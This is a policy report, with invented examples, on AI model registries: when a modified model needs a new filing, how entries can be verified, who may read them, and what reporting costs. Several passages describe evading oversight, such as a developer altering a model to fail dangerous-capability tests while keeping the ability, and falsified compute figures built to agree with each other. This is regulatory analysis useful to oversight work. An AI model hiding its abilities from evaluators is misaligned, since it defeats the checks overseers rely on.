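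The designers therefore require the developer to answer every field again once a model family has grown past set limits. The entry records the family's most capable version on each of four measures: size, total compute (including retraining), amount of training data, and specific dangerous abilities such as cyberattacks or autonomous replication. A new version needs a complete submission if it exceeds the recorded size, compute or data by 20%. It also needs one if its result on a test of dangerous abilities rises by about 20% or reaches a set score, such as 80% on a test of autonomous replication. Below these thresholds, the developer reports only the new version's name. Age separately triggers a complete submission, at two or three years depending on the passage.

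Because the strongest version determines the family's record, a weaker version can change a great deal without a new submission. If Northlight also sells Lumen Mini, trained with 2 × 10^25 operations, it could retrain Mini with five times as much compute and remain below Lumen's 1.2 × 10^26. That is reasonable as long as Mini can't do anything dangerous that Lumen can't.

If Northlight published Mini's weights, Mini would need a family of its own, because every version in a family must meet the same security requirements and have the same open-source status. If one version crosses a threshold for stricter rules, those rules apply to the whole family. Developers therefore have a reason not to put all their models into one family to save paperwork.

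The designers offer 20% only as an example. It is a low threshold for compute. In the invented figures used earlier, ten times the compute adds 10 points to a capability score, so a 20% rise adds less than one point.

The design also allows too much error for a 20% test, because a compute figure can differ from an independent assessment by 10%. If Northlight overstated the old total by 10% and understated the new one by 10%, a true rise of 25% would look like 2%. With the opposite errors, a version with no extra training would appear to have used 22% more compute. Northlight should instead report the added compute directly. A 10% error in that figure would make a 25% rise look like 22.5% or 27.5%.

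### A 25% increase under each rule

Northlight now gives Lumen another 3 × 10^25 operations of reinforcement learning and calls the result Lumen 2.2. This raises the total by 25%, from 1.2 × 10^26 to 1.5 × 10^26 operations.

| Rule | Trigger | Who it applies to | Filing for Lumen 2.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 design | 20% rise, or 2.4 × 10^25 extra operations | Northlight | Complete submission before public release |
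| EU one-third test | More than 4 × 10^25 extra operations | Another company that modifies Lumen | None from Northlight under this test |
| EU Code of Practice | Reasons for accepting the risk materially undermined | Northlight, if it signed the Code | Updated Model Report if the training has this effect |
| California and New York transparency reports | "Substantially modified" | Northlight | New report by release if Northlight's test is met |
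| New York disclosure statement | Material change to the reported facts | Northlight | None, because the company's details are the same |

The EU's one-third test helps decide whether a company that changes someone else's model becomes a provider itself. It isn't a looser version of the 20% test, and it doesn't apply when Northlight retrains Lumen, because Northlight is already Lumen's provider.

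If a hypothetical company called Egret licensed Lumen and added the same 3 × 10^25 operations, it would stay below the one-third line, but adding 4.1 × 10^25 would put it over. Egret needs to know Lumen's original compute to apply the test accurately, so Northlight has good reason to share that figure with its licensees.

The test can also miss a series of changes. If Egret sold its version to another company that added 3 × 10^25 more operations, the two companies' additions would together equal half of Lumen's original compute, though neither company would have crossed the threshold on its own. A registry could have each modifier name the model it started from and report the total compute added since the original.

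### How developers define "substantially modified"

The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* sets no numerical threshold for when a changed model needs a new transparency report. Large developers must describe in their safety frameworks how they determine when a model has changed enough to need one. Smaller frontier developers must apply the same standard but don't have to publish a test for it.

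New York uses the phrase in the same way, except that the New York State Senate text asks a large developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" the subject, while California asks it to describe how it "approaches" the subject. A general statement of principle might therefore satisfy California but not New York. A developer can probably use one test for both states, since Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) treats their definitions of catastrophic risk as identical.

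Leaving the test to developers has some advantages, since they know which changes affect their models most and can revise a test faster than a legislature can. But what the largest developers have published so far is not very specific.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* serves as the company's safety framework under California law and its public summary under the EU Code. It doesn't use the phrase "substantially modified". The closest passage describes when OpenAI will update a Model Report, its name for what California calls a transparency report. That passage covers only models subject to the EU's AI Act and refers to material changes without giving a percentage. OpenAI also publishes test details when it launches a model, so the omission may not matter for a major release, but it matters more for an update to a model that keeps its name.

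Anthropic separates its legal commitments from its voluntary ones. Its Frontier Compliance Framework has to satisfy California law, so officials should look there for its test of substantial modification. Its better-known Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary. In its outline of a proposed federal law, Anthropic also suggests that developers update their system cards "if models are substantially modified", but it gives no numerical threshold.

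Anthropic's voluntary policy relies on reports that cover several models at once. According to Anthropic, version 3.0 of the policy introduced Risk Reports on all its deployed models in February 2026, and version 3.3 refined the rules for updates on individual models between those reports. These reports help in judging a company's overall risk, but a registry would still need to record which model version had changed and when.

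An internal body at Google DeepMind must approve a documented safety case before the company deploys a model widely, according to ConductAtlas' *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*. An outsider can't use this release rule to determine how much an existing model must change before Google owes California a new report.

An official with Lumen 2.2's training log therefore couldn't predict whether these companies would report the same 25% increase. The law penalizes large developers that don't follow their own frameworks, but it is hard to prove that a company broke a vague rule.

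The timing rules leave another gap because a developer has 30 days to publish a material change to its framework. Northlight could raise its threshold on 1 June, release Lumen 2.2 on 2 June without a new report, and not publish the new threshold until 1 July. California and New York could close this gap by requiring developers to publish a change to the test before relying on it.

DIGIT has the power to make rules implementing New York's Act, so it could probably set a minimum test for when a change is substantial. For example, it could treat a 20% rise in compute or a jump in a dangerous ability as substantial, while letting developers adopt stricter tests.

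### Choosing the baseline

A percentage test needs a baseline. McKernon and colleagues compare each new version with the "previously most capable model", but that model could be a version for which the developer filed only a name. Northlight could then avoid another complete submission by training Lumen in steps that are each too small to meet the test.

The table shows four updates of 19% each, starting from Lumen's original complete submission.

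| Version | Training compute | Rise over previous version | Rise over last complete submission | Filing if measured from last complete submission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Lumen | 1.20 × 10^26 | – | – | Complete |
| Update A | 1.43 × 10^26 | 19% | 19% | Short notice |
| Update B | 1.70 × 10^26 | 19% | 42% | Complete |
| Update C | 2.02 × 10^26 | 19% | 19% | Short notice |
| Update D | 2.41 × 10^26 | 19% | 42% | Complete |

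No update reaches 20% when compared with the previous version, although the four updates together double Lumen's compute (1.19^4 ≈ 2.0). When compared with the last complete submission, Update B exceeds 20% and triggers a new submission. This becomes the new baseline, so Update D triggers another. If Northlight made a 19% update every three months, the moving baseline would allow Lumen's compute to quadruple in two years, when the age limit would require a new family.

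The moving baseline also doesn't work for record-keeping. If Northlight files only a name for Update A, the registry has no compute figure to compare with Update B's. Officials would have to ask for the missing number or trust Northlight's calculation. A short notice should therefore include the new version's compute, size and data, even when none of them has changed by 20%.

A registry could instead compare every new model with a fixed baseline. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.5, it committed to writing a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model that clearly exceeded Opus 4.5's capabilities. It published one for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Anthropic can't avoid this commitment by improving its models in small steps, because each one is still compared with Opus 4.5. But as models improve, nearly every new frontier model will exceed a fixed baseline, and the test will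 no longer separate large changes from small ones. The last complete submission is a better baseline for a registry because it changes only when officials receive a full set of new facts.

The same rule should apply to slow changes in other fields. Northlight might allow Lumen to work alone for one hour, then two, then four, with each change too small to seem important. Officials should compare the new limit with the one in the last complete submission.

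### Changes that add little or no compute

A compute test would barely detect some of the largest changes in what a model can do. In Epoch AI's example, a reasoning model matches an older model that had ten times as much pre-training, but its post-training adds only 10% to the cost of pre-training. If compute rose in proportion, the registry would require only the new version's name under the 20% test. Even half that saving in pre-training would justify new test results.

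Other gains need no training. In 2026, different software settings or more reasoning effort gave GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra much higher scores on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games. A registry therefore can't assume that a model's abilities stay the same if its weights don't change, although gains on puzzle games don't show that its ability to build weapons or break into networks would rise as much.

Small fine-tunes are the easiest case because they at least produce a new version with a new name. For example, Northlight could train Lumen on a narrow set of hacking problems and report the new version as "Lumen 2.1 Security". It should also report what changed, so that officials don't have to guess from the name.

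A developer can give a model new tools or longer reasoning without releasing a new version. If Northlight connects Lumen to a code editor and lets it work overnight, or lets customers use ten times as much compute on each answer, the weights and training compute stay the same. An entry should therefore describe the product as well as the weights, and date each change to the tools and limits.

Removing a safeguard is different because the model already had the underlying ability. Suppose Lumen could explain how to attack a power station, but a filter blocked the answer. If Northlight removed the filter, more people could use that ability, but Lumen's capability score with safeguards off would stay the same. A test based only on the model's best score would miss this change, so removing a safeguard needs its own trigger.

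Publishing the weights has the largest effect of these changes, because it lets anyone with a copy make all the others. Northlight should fill in every field again before publication, even if it has not trained Lumen any further.

McKernon and colleagues rely on the twice-yearly check of every entry to catch changes like these. The check is a sensible backstop, but a developer could publish the weights the day after one check and have no reason to report the change until the next one.

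Sometimes a model's known abilities change because testing methods improve. In its 2024 review, Anthropic acknowledged that some of its evaluations had left out basic methods for drawing out a model's abilities, such as letting it reason in steps or choosing the best of several answers, though it considered the risk of a large underestimate low. OpenAI treats one-time tests of a model's abilities as a lower bound, partly because the software and methods around models keep improving. A developer that learns that an old model is more capable than it reported should update the entry, even if the model hasn't changed.

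### Grounds for updating an EU Model Report

The EU Code uses a broader trigger than compute: whether something has materially undermined the developer's case for accepting the model's risks. OpenAI gives three examples:

- further post-training has materially changed what the model can do;
- the way people use the model, or the way OpenAI has built it into its systems, has materially increased the risk;
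- a serious incident has occurred.

These grounds would cover several of the changes that the 20% test misses. A small fine-tune for hacking would count if it materially changed Lumen's abilities, regardless of how much compute it used. A new tool would count if it made Lumen much more dangerous. Events outside the developer's control can also trigger the duty, so developers have to keep looking for them. Kyrychenko and colleagues explain that the Code requires companies to monitor their models after release, for example by collecting user feedback and information about breaches, and to decide whether the Model Report needs an update.

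The weakness of this approach is that "materially" is open to interpretation. Northlight might conclude that Lumen 2.2's better hacking score leaves its safety case intact because its filters still work. The AI Office might disagree, but it would first have to find out that the score had risen.

The regular six-month check should catch changes that a developer dismissed at the time, but OpenAI's version is narrower than the Code's. The Code lets a developer skip the update only if the model's abilities, tendencies and access to tools are all unchanged, whereas OpenAI's exception mentions only abilities. Read literally, OpenAI's wording would let it skip the update after giving a model new tools, as long as the model was no more capable. The separate requirement to update for riskier uses would probably still apply, so this may be loose drafting rather than a real gap.

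OpenAI also describes "light touch" evaluations, which are quicker tests that help it decide whether a model needs more safeguards or a new report. It may run them when it releases an updated model or has reason to believe the risks have changed. Kyrychenko and colleagues interpret the Code's "trigger points" more narrowly, as amounts of training compute. OpenAI's interpretation is more useful for changed models, since a model can become more dangerous without further training.

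A registry could make these quick tests compulsory. Northlight would run a short set of hacking, biology and autonomy tests on each new version and include the results in its notice. If the results had barely changed, the notice would be enough. If they had risen sharply, Northlight would run the full tests and file a complete submission. Officials would have some evidence about every version without requiring months of work on each.

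### When a test result has jumped

A capability trigger needs a more precise definition than the one suggested in the 2024 design, a 20% rise in a test result, which could mean percentage points or a share of the old score. If Lumen's success rate at taking over a simulated network rises from 8% to 10%, the increase is 2 percentage points, or 25% of the old score, so it meets the trigger only under the second definition.

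Both readings cause problems. If 20% means a share of the old score, two extra successes in 100 attempts would trigger a complete submission, even though they could easily be due to luck. A model that scored 90% could never trigger the rule, because it would need to score 108%. If 20% means percentage points, Lumen could go from 8% to 27% without triggering the rule, even though it would have passed Northlight's own danger threshold of 20%.

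A better trigger would use the distance to the danger threshold. Lumen started 12 points below Northlight's threshold, so a complete submission could be due when a new version closed half that distance, at 14%, or crossed the threshold. Officials would then learn of a dangerous trend while they still had time to respond. The same rule could apply to tests where a lower score is more dangerous, such as the share of harmful requests a model refuses.

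Northlight would have to run more attempts to use the rule reliably. With only 100 attempts per version, the difference between 8% and 14% could be due to chance. It would need a little over 400 attempts per version to have about an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size. Where a test is too expensive to repeat that often, the developer could report the uncertainty and treat a doubtful result as a jump. OpenAI has been similarly cautious with its own thresholds, treating models as having crossed one when it couldn't rule this out, even without direct evidence that they had.

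A capability trigger will never be as easy to apply as a compute trigger. In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached one of its thresholds for automating AI research, but warned that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. A registry should therefore use a capability trigger to catch dangerous changes that need little compute, along with a compute trigger for large changes that capability tests miss.

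### Declaring routine changes in advance

Developers can foresee many of their updates. If Northlight plans to fine-tune Lumen every month to improve its grammar in different languages, officials would learn very little from twelve notices a year. Northlight could instead describe the planned changes once and agree to stay within stated limits.

The US Food and Drug Administration has a similar arrangement for medical software. A manufacturer can submit a plan for future changes along with its product. If the agency authorizes the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. A registry would have to work somewhat differently, because it records facts and doesn't approve products. The registry office could publish the limits every plan must stay within, and a developer whose plan did so could use it without waiting for permission.

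Northlight's plan for Lumen might look like this:

| Part of the plan | Northlight's commitment |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Monthly fine-tuning for grammar and translation |
| Compute | No more than 10^24 operations per update and 10^25 in total |
| Tools and safeguards | No changes |
| Test before each update | Short hacking, biology and autonomy tests |
| Limit on results | No dangerous ability closes more than a quarter of the distance to its threshold |
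| Expiry | One year, or the next complete submission if earlier |

The total limit prevents the baseline problem from returning. Twelve updates of the maximum size would use 1.2 × 10^25 operations, so Northlight would reach the limit before the end of the year. At that point, the updates would have added only about 8% to Lumen's compute.

Developers would have an incentive to write broad plans, such as "improvements to performance", so the office should accept only changes with a stated purpose and limits that someone could check afterwards. New tools, weaker safeguards and published weights should never qualify. If an update failed its test or went over a limit, Northlight would have to file as if the plan didn't exist.

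### Which filing each change should need

The table below combines these tests, and no government has adopted it. A short notice would list the version's name, the model it came from, the change, the added compute and the results of the quick tests. In a complete submission, the developer would fill in every field again from scratch. All comparisons are with the last complete submission.

| Type of change | Filing |
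|---|---|
| New logo, price or screen layout | No notice |
| Fine-tuning within a pre-declared plan | No separate notice; list the versions at the next regular check |
| Other fine-tuning, with little change in test results | Short notice |
| Compute, size or data up by less than 20% | Short notice |
| Compute, size or data up by 20% or more | Complete submission |
| Dangerous ability closes half the distance to its threshold, or crosses it | Complete submission, whatever the compute |
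| New tool, or more time to work without approval | Short notice; complete submission if test results jump |
| Longer reasoning or more attempts per request | Short notice if the developer raises the limit substantially; complete submission if test results jump |
| Safeguard removed or weakened | Short notice with results for the new set-up; complete submission if it makes a dangerous ability widely available |
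| Weights published or shared with outside researchers | Complete submission |
| Weaker security for the weights | Short notice |
| New evidence that an unchanged model is more dangerous than reported | Short notice; complete submission if a result crosses a threshold |
| Another company modifies the model | Short notice from that company naming the original; complete submission if it adds more than a third of the original compute or test results jump |

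If a change fits more than one row, the developer should follow the strictest one. Lumen 2.2 would need a complete submission because its compute rose by 25%, even if its test results stayed the same. Lumen 2.1 Security would also need one if its hacking score reached 14%, even after a single afternoon of fine-tuning.

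## Checking entries and deciding who may read them

A developer could meet all of these deadlines and still file false answers. An entry contains the developer's own claims, and a reader can't tell from the form whether a training compute of 1.2 × 10^26 operations is accurate, mistaken or invented.

In *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024), Reuel and colleagues suggest registries as one way to keep track of models that change often, but they consider it unclear what information a registry should store and how anyone could verify it. The registry design that McKernon and colleagues published two months later lists the information in detail but covers verification much less thoroughly.

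A registry makes checking easier in one respect, because it gives officials a specific claim to test. Finding out from scratch what data a model was trained on is hard, but confirming or refuting a statement that it was trained on a particular dataset is somewhat easier.

| Check | What it can test | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Company and securities records | Legal name, addresses, many owners | Everything about the model |
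| Comparison between fields | Compute, parameters, tokens, chips, training dates | False figures that agree with each other |
| Cloud, chip and power records | Sites, dates, number of chips, upper limit on compute | What the chips were doing |
| Outside evaluation | Test results, safeguards, tools | Compute, owners, most data sources |
| Audit of the developer's records | Most fields, including security and internal use | Anything the developer didn't record or managed to hide |
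| Whistleblowers | Omitted tests, weak security, undeclared models | Anything that staff don't know or won't report |

### False figures that agree

Comparing fields is the easiest check, and it catches careless developers, but a careful one can get around it. Suppose Northlight wants to keep Lumen below New York's threshold, so it reports 4 × 10^11 active parameters instead of 5 × 10^11, and 56 days of training instead of 70. The two methods of calculating compute then give 9.6 × 10^25 and 9.7 × 10^25 operations. An official would see that the two estimates agree closely, even though both are false.

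To catch this, the official needs a record that Northlight didn't write. Northlight's cloud provider, Cirrus, billed it for 50,000 chips for 70 days, or 84 million chip-hours. The false entry accounts for only 67 million. Northlight could reply that it spent the other 17 million on failed experiments, which the EU's counting rule excludes. The bill therefore sets an upper limit on Lumen's compute and gives the official a reason to ask about the difference, but it doesn't show whether the 17 million should have been counted.

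Chips themselves might provide better evidence. Reuel and colleagues describe three approaches:

- **Location.** Trusted servers could measure how quickly a chip responds. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers within 2 milliseconds can't be more than 300 kilometres away.
- **Signed records.** Some chips have a sealed area, called a trusted execution environment, that could sign a statement about the program it ran. In 2024, these systems mostly didn't work across many AI chips at once, and a training run like Lumen's uses tens of thousands.
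- **Retraining.** The developer could save a digital fingerprint of the weights at intervals, along with a record of the training. Inspectors could then use that record on a neutral computing cluster to see whether it produces the same weights. Random variation in training makes this difficult, and so does the size of the largest models.

A related technique, proof-of-learning, is of limited use here. It lets a developer prove that it did the computation needed to produce a model, which could help in a dispute over stolen weights. But a developer trying to escape registration wants to hide computation, and proof of some computation doesn't show that there was no more. Researchers have also found ways to fake these proofs with little computation.

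### Checking data and test results

Training data is probably the hardest field to verify. One proposed protocol lets a developer prove that particular data produced particular weights, but the developer must show the verifier its data, weights and code. The protocol can miss small amounts of harmful data, which is a serious weakness if the registry is meant to record training on virus genomes. It also doesn't work for reinforcement learning, where much of the data is generated during training.

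Officials could instead use a membership inference test, which looks for signs that a model was trained on a given text, such as an unusually high probability for the text's exact wording. The test doesn't require access to the training data. It is better suited to a specific question, such as whether Lumen was trained on one newspaper's articles, than to checking a list of everything in a 20-trillion-token corpus.

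Test results are easier to check, because an outside evaluator can run the test again under the conditions in the entry. But the developer could alter the model before the evaluator tests it. Guha, Lawrence and colleagues warn in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* that a developer could subtly modify a model to fail a test while keeping the underlying ability. Volkswagen similarly used software to cheat emissions tests. An evaluator should therefore also test the ordinary service through an anonymous customer account, although this won't show what the model can do with its safeguards off.

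Checking an entry also involves establishing whether the evaluator tested the model that customers use. Reuel and colleagues outline a system in which secure hardware issues a certificate for the version an auditor examined, including the software that processes its inputs and outputs, and a public registry stores it. Each later answer to a customer would also come with a certificate, which would no longer match the stored one if the developer had changed anything. This would be strong evidence, but it would slow the service down, and developers may change their models more often than auditors can examine them. Recording a hash of the weights in the entry would be a simpler but less complete check.

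### Audits and whistleblowers

An auditor with access to Northlight's logs, contracts and staff could check most of the fields that outsiders can't, including who can access the weights and which models employees use. Guha and colleagues argue that some claims can be checked only this way, and that regulators may lack the authority or capacity to do it.

ClinicalTrials.gov, the US register of clinical trials, has been cited as a warning. In a sample of trials, almost 55% broke federal reporting requirements. Late reports could incur penalties of thousands of dollars a day, but officials avoided punishing anyone. The register's update rules are a good example to follow, but its record shows that detailed rules achieve little if nobody enforces them.

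Guha and colleagues also worry that registrations could overwhelm a regulator. That is a stronger objection to a broad registry than to one for frontier models, which might have only a few dozen entries. With so few, the difficulty is checking each entry in enough depth.

Auditors can save effort by checking a random sample of fields. Suppose Lumen's entry has 40 fields and an auditor checks 10. If four fields are false, the auditor has about a 70% chance of finding at least one. If only one is false, the chance falls to 25%. Random checks are therefore much better at catching sloppy developers than at catching a single deliberate lie. Officials should always check the fields that a developer has most reason to falsify, such as a compute figure just below a threshold.

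The choice of auditor matters too. McKernon and colleagues want governments to run the registry themselves with little outsourcing, and cite as warnings the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis and Boeing's role in certifying its own aircraft. Kolt and colleagues are more open to private auditors, provided regulators approve them. Approval may not be enough if the developer can still choose the most lenient auditor, so it would be better for the registry office to assign the auditor and charge the developer for the audit.

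Employees may know about a false entry long before an auditor arrives. An engineer might know that Northlight ran twelve hacking tests and reported only eight, or that a security exception marked as closed is still open. Employees' reports can be mistaken or malicious, so officials should treat them as a reason to investigate rather than as proof.

In New York, members of the public can report suspected critical safety incidents, and the Act doesn't exclude employees. DIGIT must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review the public's. A false entry isn't a critical safety incident, so the engineer would have no dedicated channel for reporting it. The Act has no whistleblower clause, although protections in other state laws still apply. California's SB 53 does require whistleblower protections, according to The Paypers.

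### Powers and penalties

New York has two separate sets of penalties. DIGIT can fine a developer $1,000 a day for failing to file a disclosure statement or for leaving false information in one uncorrected. The Attorney General has to sue the developer to obtain the larger fines, which are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Grounds for suing include missing documents, unreported incidents, and false statements about catastrophic risk or the developer's safety framework. National Law Review reports that the Attorney General announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on 17 November 2026.

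A full year of the daily penalty comes to $365,000, less than 0.1% of revenue for even the smallest company that must file. It is also unclear when the penalty starts. It applies to each day that a developer "fails to correct false information", so a developer could argue that it owes nothing if it corrects the statement as soon as DIGIT finds the error.

Neither set of penalties clearly covers a false compute figure. The law doesn't list compute among the required contents of the disclosure statement, and a figure in a system card may not count as a statement about catastrophic risk. The larger penalties also don't apply to frontier developers below the $500 million threshold.

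New York's powers to check entries are even weaker. The version of the Act signed in December 2025 required an annual independent audit of each large developer's safety protocol and made developers give state officials access to unredacted documents, according to Mondaq's *New York Enacts RAISE Act For AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*. The final text drops both requirements and gives DIGIT no express power to inspect developers or test their models. Developers must keep unredacted copies but don't have to show them to DIGIT, though the Attorney General could presumably obtain them in a lawsuit.

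A new research centre at Binghamton University may fill part of this gap. Infobae reports that the centre, which has $55 million in donations and capital, will independently evaluate advanced AI systems and help DIGIT review companies' safety frameworks. But the Act gives it no right to see unreleased models or internal records, so it will have to rely on developers' cooperation or test only what any customer can use.

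Illinois goes further by requiring independent compliance audits under SB 315. These could show whether Northlight ran the tests it promised, but they wouldn't necessarily verify facts such as Lumen's compute or who owns its weights.

The European Commission has the strongest powers of the three. Since August 2026, it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Article 91 lets it demand documents and information. If those are insufficient, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model, appoint independent experts and request access through an API or to the source code. A provider that refuses, or supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, risks the same fine as one that fails to publish a training-data summary. The AI Office first formally used these powers when it sent information requests in late August. Neither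 article mentions visits to data centres, so officials may have to rely on documents to check compute location and physical security.

McKernon and colleagues expect customers to do most of the enforcement. Businesses would be fined for failing to check that a model was registered. This duty could begin 6 to 12 months after the registry opens. A phone maker would then refuse to install an unregistered model, and the model's developer would lose far more than $1,000 a day. This should work well against missing entries but do almost nothing about false ones, because the phone maker can see only that an entry exists.

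Penalties should also allow for honest mistakes. Kolt and colleagues suggest sanctions for negligent as well as deliberate misreporting, which would encourage developers to check their figures. But a developer that finds an old error needs a reason to admit it. A registry could waive the penalty for an error that wasn't deliberate if the developer corrects the entry before officials ask about it.

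### Three levels of access

McKernon and colleagues would keep the registry confidential at first. Only approved officials could read the entries, but anyone could search for a model to see whether its developer had registered it. Kolt and colleagues would set access according to the type of information. Details of development and deployment would go only to government, while information about risks and safeguards would also go to independent experts and to developers that contribute information. They admit that these categories overlap, since a new method of training a model to follow its instructions, for example, is both a safeguard and a commercial advantage.

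A registry could combine these ideas in three parts:

| Part | Readers | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Anyone | Developer, model and version names, registration number, status, release date, links to published reports |
| Regulatory | Registry staff, and other officials with a stated need | Owners, compute and its inputs, data mix, test results, release plans, internal use |
| Restricted | A few named officials, on a separate system | Training sites, holders of full copies of the weights, security exceptions, hazardous test details |

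Other developers and outside experts could receive extracts from the regulatory part. If Northlight found that a common safety filter failed against a certain attack, competitors would need to know about the attack but not Lumen's architecture. Kolt and colleagues suggest removing the developer's name from some reports, though readers might guess who it is from the tests.

Business users need only the public part. McKernon and colleagues propose a unique identifier for each model and a digital certificate or logo that developers can display. They compare the certificate to the padlock in a web browser, but also call it a "stamp of approval", which is misleading because officials would not have approved anything. The certificate or logo should state that registration doesn't mean the model has been found safe.

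The strongest argument for making more of the registry public is that outsiders find errors. The AI Accountability Lab could identify missing and vague training-data summaries only because the EU requires providers to publish them. McKernon and colleagues note that a private registry would face less public scrutiny and less resistance from developers. It would be easier to set up, but more mistakes would go unnoticed. Officials could publish rounded compute figures and summaries of test results a year after a model's release, once competitors had less to gain from them.

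New York's rules on access are incomplete. The Act exempts incident reports and reports of internal-use assessments from the state's Freedom of Information Law, under which anyone can request government records. The exemption doesn't cover disclosure statements. DIGIT must publish a list of the developers that have filed, without their contact details, but nothing in the Act makes the rest of the statement confidential. A journalist could therefore request a developer's list of owners. DIGIT might still withhold parts of it under the general exemptions for trade secrets and personal privacy.

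This would matter more if DIGIT added compute locations or weight security to the disclosure statement, because those answers would lack the express protection that incident reports have. The general exemptions would probably cover much of the information, but developers would have to argue for them case by case. The legislature should decide whether to protect such details before DIGIT asks for them.

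The exemption for internal-use reports also has a drafting problem, because it refers to reports under section 1421 of the Act, while section 1422 requires the quarterly summaries. A court would probably protect the summaries anyway, since the Act requires a confidential way to submit them, but someone could argue from the New York State Senate text that the exemption doesn't cover them.

### If someone breaks into the registry

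Confidentiality rules don't prevent records from being stolen. The 2015 theft from the US Office of Personnel Management is an uncomfortable precedent because the agency held sensitive information to help officials make decisions about security, as a registry would. The stolen records included background investigations and millions of fingerprints, which people can't change.

A thief who broke into an AI registry wouldn't get any model weights, and some of the stolen information, such as release plans, would soon lose its value. But the registry would hold information about every major developer in one place. A foreign intelligence agency could compare the developers' security, choose the weakest and learn which models were worth stealing, without breaking into each company first.

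Encryption and staff checks would help protect the registry, and McKernon and colleagues suggest drawing on ISO/IEC 27001, an international standard for information security. Leaving the most dangerous details at the developer's office would be safer still, as would deleting old security exceptions once an auditor has confirmed the fixes. The restricted part should also record every time someone opens a file, so that someone notices if an official reads forty entries in a night.

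Sharing information creates more copies to protect. Kolt and colleagues would send biological information to biosecurity agencies and hacking results to cybersecurity agencies, rather than sending everything to every agency. New York lets DIGIT share incident reports and internal-use summaries with other government bodies. When it does so, DIGIT "may consider" the risk to a developer's cybersecurity, but doesn't have to.

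The danger of a breach justifies keeping the restricted part small and separate. It is a poor reason to hide a model's name, developer and status, since a thief gains little from facts already on the company's website. If someone steals confidential entries, developers need to know at once so they can move weights or change credentials. New York's Act sets deadlines for developers to report incidents to DIGIT, but none for DIGIT to tell developers that someone has stolen their filings.

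## Reporting burden and usefulness to regulators

A registry creates work and delay as well as the risk of a stolen filing. Developers' staff have to prepare each entry, lawyers check it, and officials read it. A release may have to wait for a form, and a company that operates in several places may have to file the same facts several times. Most of these burdens are small for a company that can afford to train a frontier model, but the effort is wasted if nobody uses the information.

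### What a filing costs

The most useful official estimate comes from the BIS rule, which never took effect. In the Federal Register (2024), BIS estimated that its survey would take all respondents a combined 5,000 hours a year, and that between zero and 15 companies exceeded its thresholds. It gave no wage rate or dollar cost.

If fifteen companies shared the 5,000 hours, each would spend an average of 333 hours, or 83 hours on each quarterly filing. That average is closer to a minimum for each company than a maximum, since each would spend 1,000 hours if only five companies shared the total. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *CTEC Comments AI Models Computing Commerce Final* (2024) instead treats 333 hours as the maximum.

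Assuming that a filing takes 83 hours regardless of the reporting schedule, and that engineers and lawyers cost an average of $300 an hour, each filing costs about $25,000.

| Schedule | Filings a year | Hours a year | Cost a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarterly | 4 | 333 | $100,000 |
| Six-monthly | 2 | 167 | $50,000 |
| Event-driven, one major release | 1 | 83 | $25,000 |
| Event-driven, five major releases | 5 | 417 | $125,000 |

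Filing every six months instead of quarterly would probably cut the burden by less than half, because each report would cover twice as many months. Event-driven filing is more burdensome than quarterly filing for a company that releases models often, but every filing concerns a new model. A quarterly filing may contain nothing new, although BIS would have let a company with no changes send a simple notice.

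Industry groups thought the official estimate was too low. The Chamber based its objection on a survey of its members, and SIIA (2024), a trade association for software and information companies, on its members' experience. Neither offered another figure, but the Chamber's explanation is plausible because the answers would have to come from the teams that run data centres, build models, test them, forecast customers' demand and give legal advice. National Law Review divides the work of complying with New York's law among a similar range of staff.

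By BIS's estimate, quarterly filing would cost $100,000 a year, or 0.02% of revenue for a company at New York's $500 million threshold. If that estimate is ten times too low, the cost would be $1 million, or 0.2%. Neither amount would change a large developer's plans, though the developer may find it harder to spare the few engineers who understand a training run than to spare the money.

The Chamber asked for annual reports, and SIIA asked for annual or twice-yearly ones. Annual reports would reduce the hours spent on reporting, but officials would often learn about a model long after its release. IAPS's *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements* warns that even quarterly reports might miss rapid breakthroughs, and recommends that BIS also request reports between the regular dates.

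### A small firm that fine-tunes an open model

The same form would be much harder on a small company. Fulmar, an invented firm with 12 employees and $2 million in revenue, downloads an open model and fine-tunes it every month for law firms. A single 83-hour filing would cost 1.25% of its revenue. If it had to file for every version, it would spend 1,000 hours and $300,000 a year, or 15% of its revenue.

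Fulmar wouldn't have had to file under the BIS proposal, which applied to a company that conducted a training run of more than 10^26 operations or acquired a very large computing cluster. It probably wouldn't be a frontier developer in New York either, and its revenue is far too low for registration there. A registry meant to track modified models could let Fulmar describe its routine changes once and list the new versions every six months. If each list took two hours, the cost would be $1,200 a year.

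The Center for Data Innovation's *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Proposed Rule* (2024) raises a different problem, that an open model built by volunteers in several countries may have no clear owner. BIS would have asked who owned and possessed the weights, and an informal project could have counted as a company because the definition included "any other organized group of persons". But few volunteer projects could have paid for 10^26 operations, and whoever supplied the chips would have been easy to identify. The objection is stronger against rules for modified models, because many people can afford to fine-tune one.

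### Costs that the hours leave out

Delaying a release could cost a developer far more than filing the form. A company with $500 million in annual revenue earns about $1.4 million a day. If a new model would bring in a tenth of that, a week's delay would cost about $960,000, nearly ten times the assumed cost of a year's quarterly filings, though some of those sales would only be postponed. The BIS rule wouldn't have caused such delays because it didn't require companies to wait for a reply before training or releasing a model. A registry can avoid them by issuing a registration number automatically when a developer files.

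Legal exposure also adds hours. New York's maximum penalty for a first violation is 40 times the assumed cost of a filing, so lawyers will check every sentence and may remove some useful ones. SIIA asked BIS to allow open-ended answers to some questions. For example, a company asked whether it would pause development after a bad test result might prefer to explain which safeguards it would add. A comment box beside each answer would help, as long as the developer still had to answer the question.

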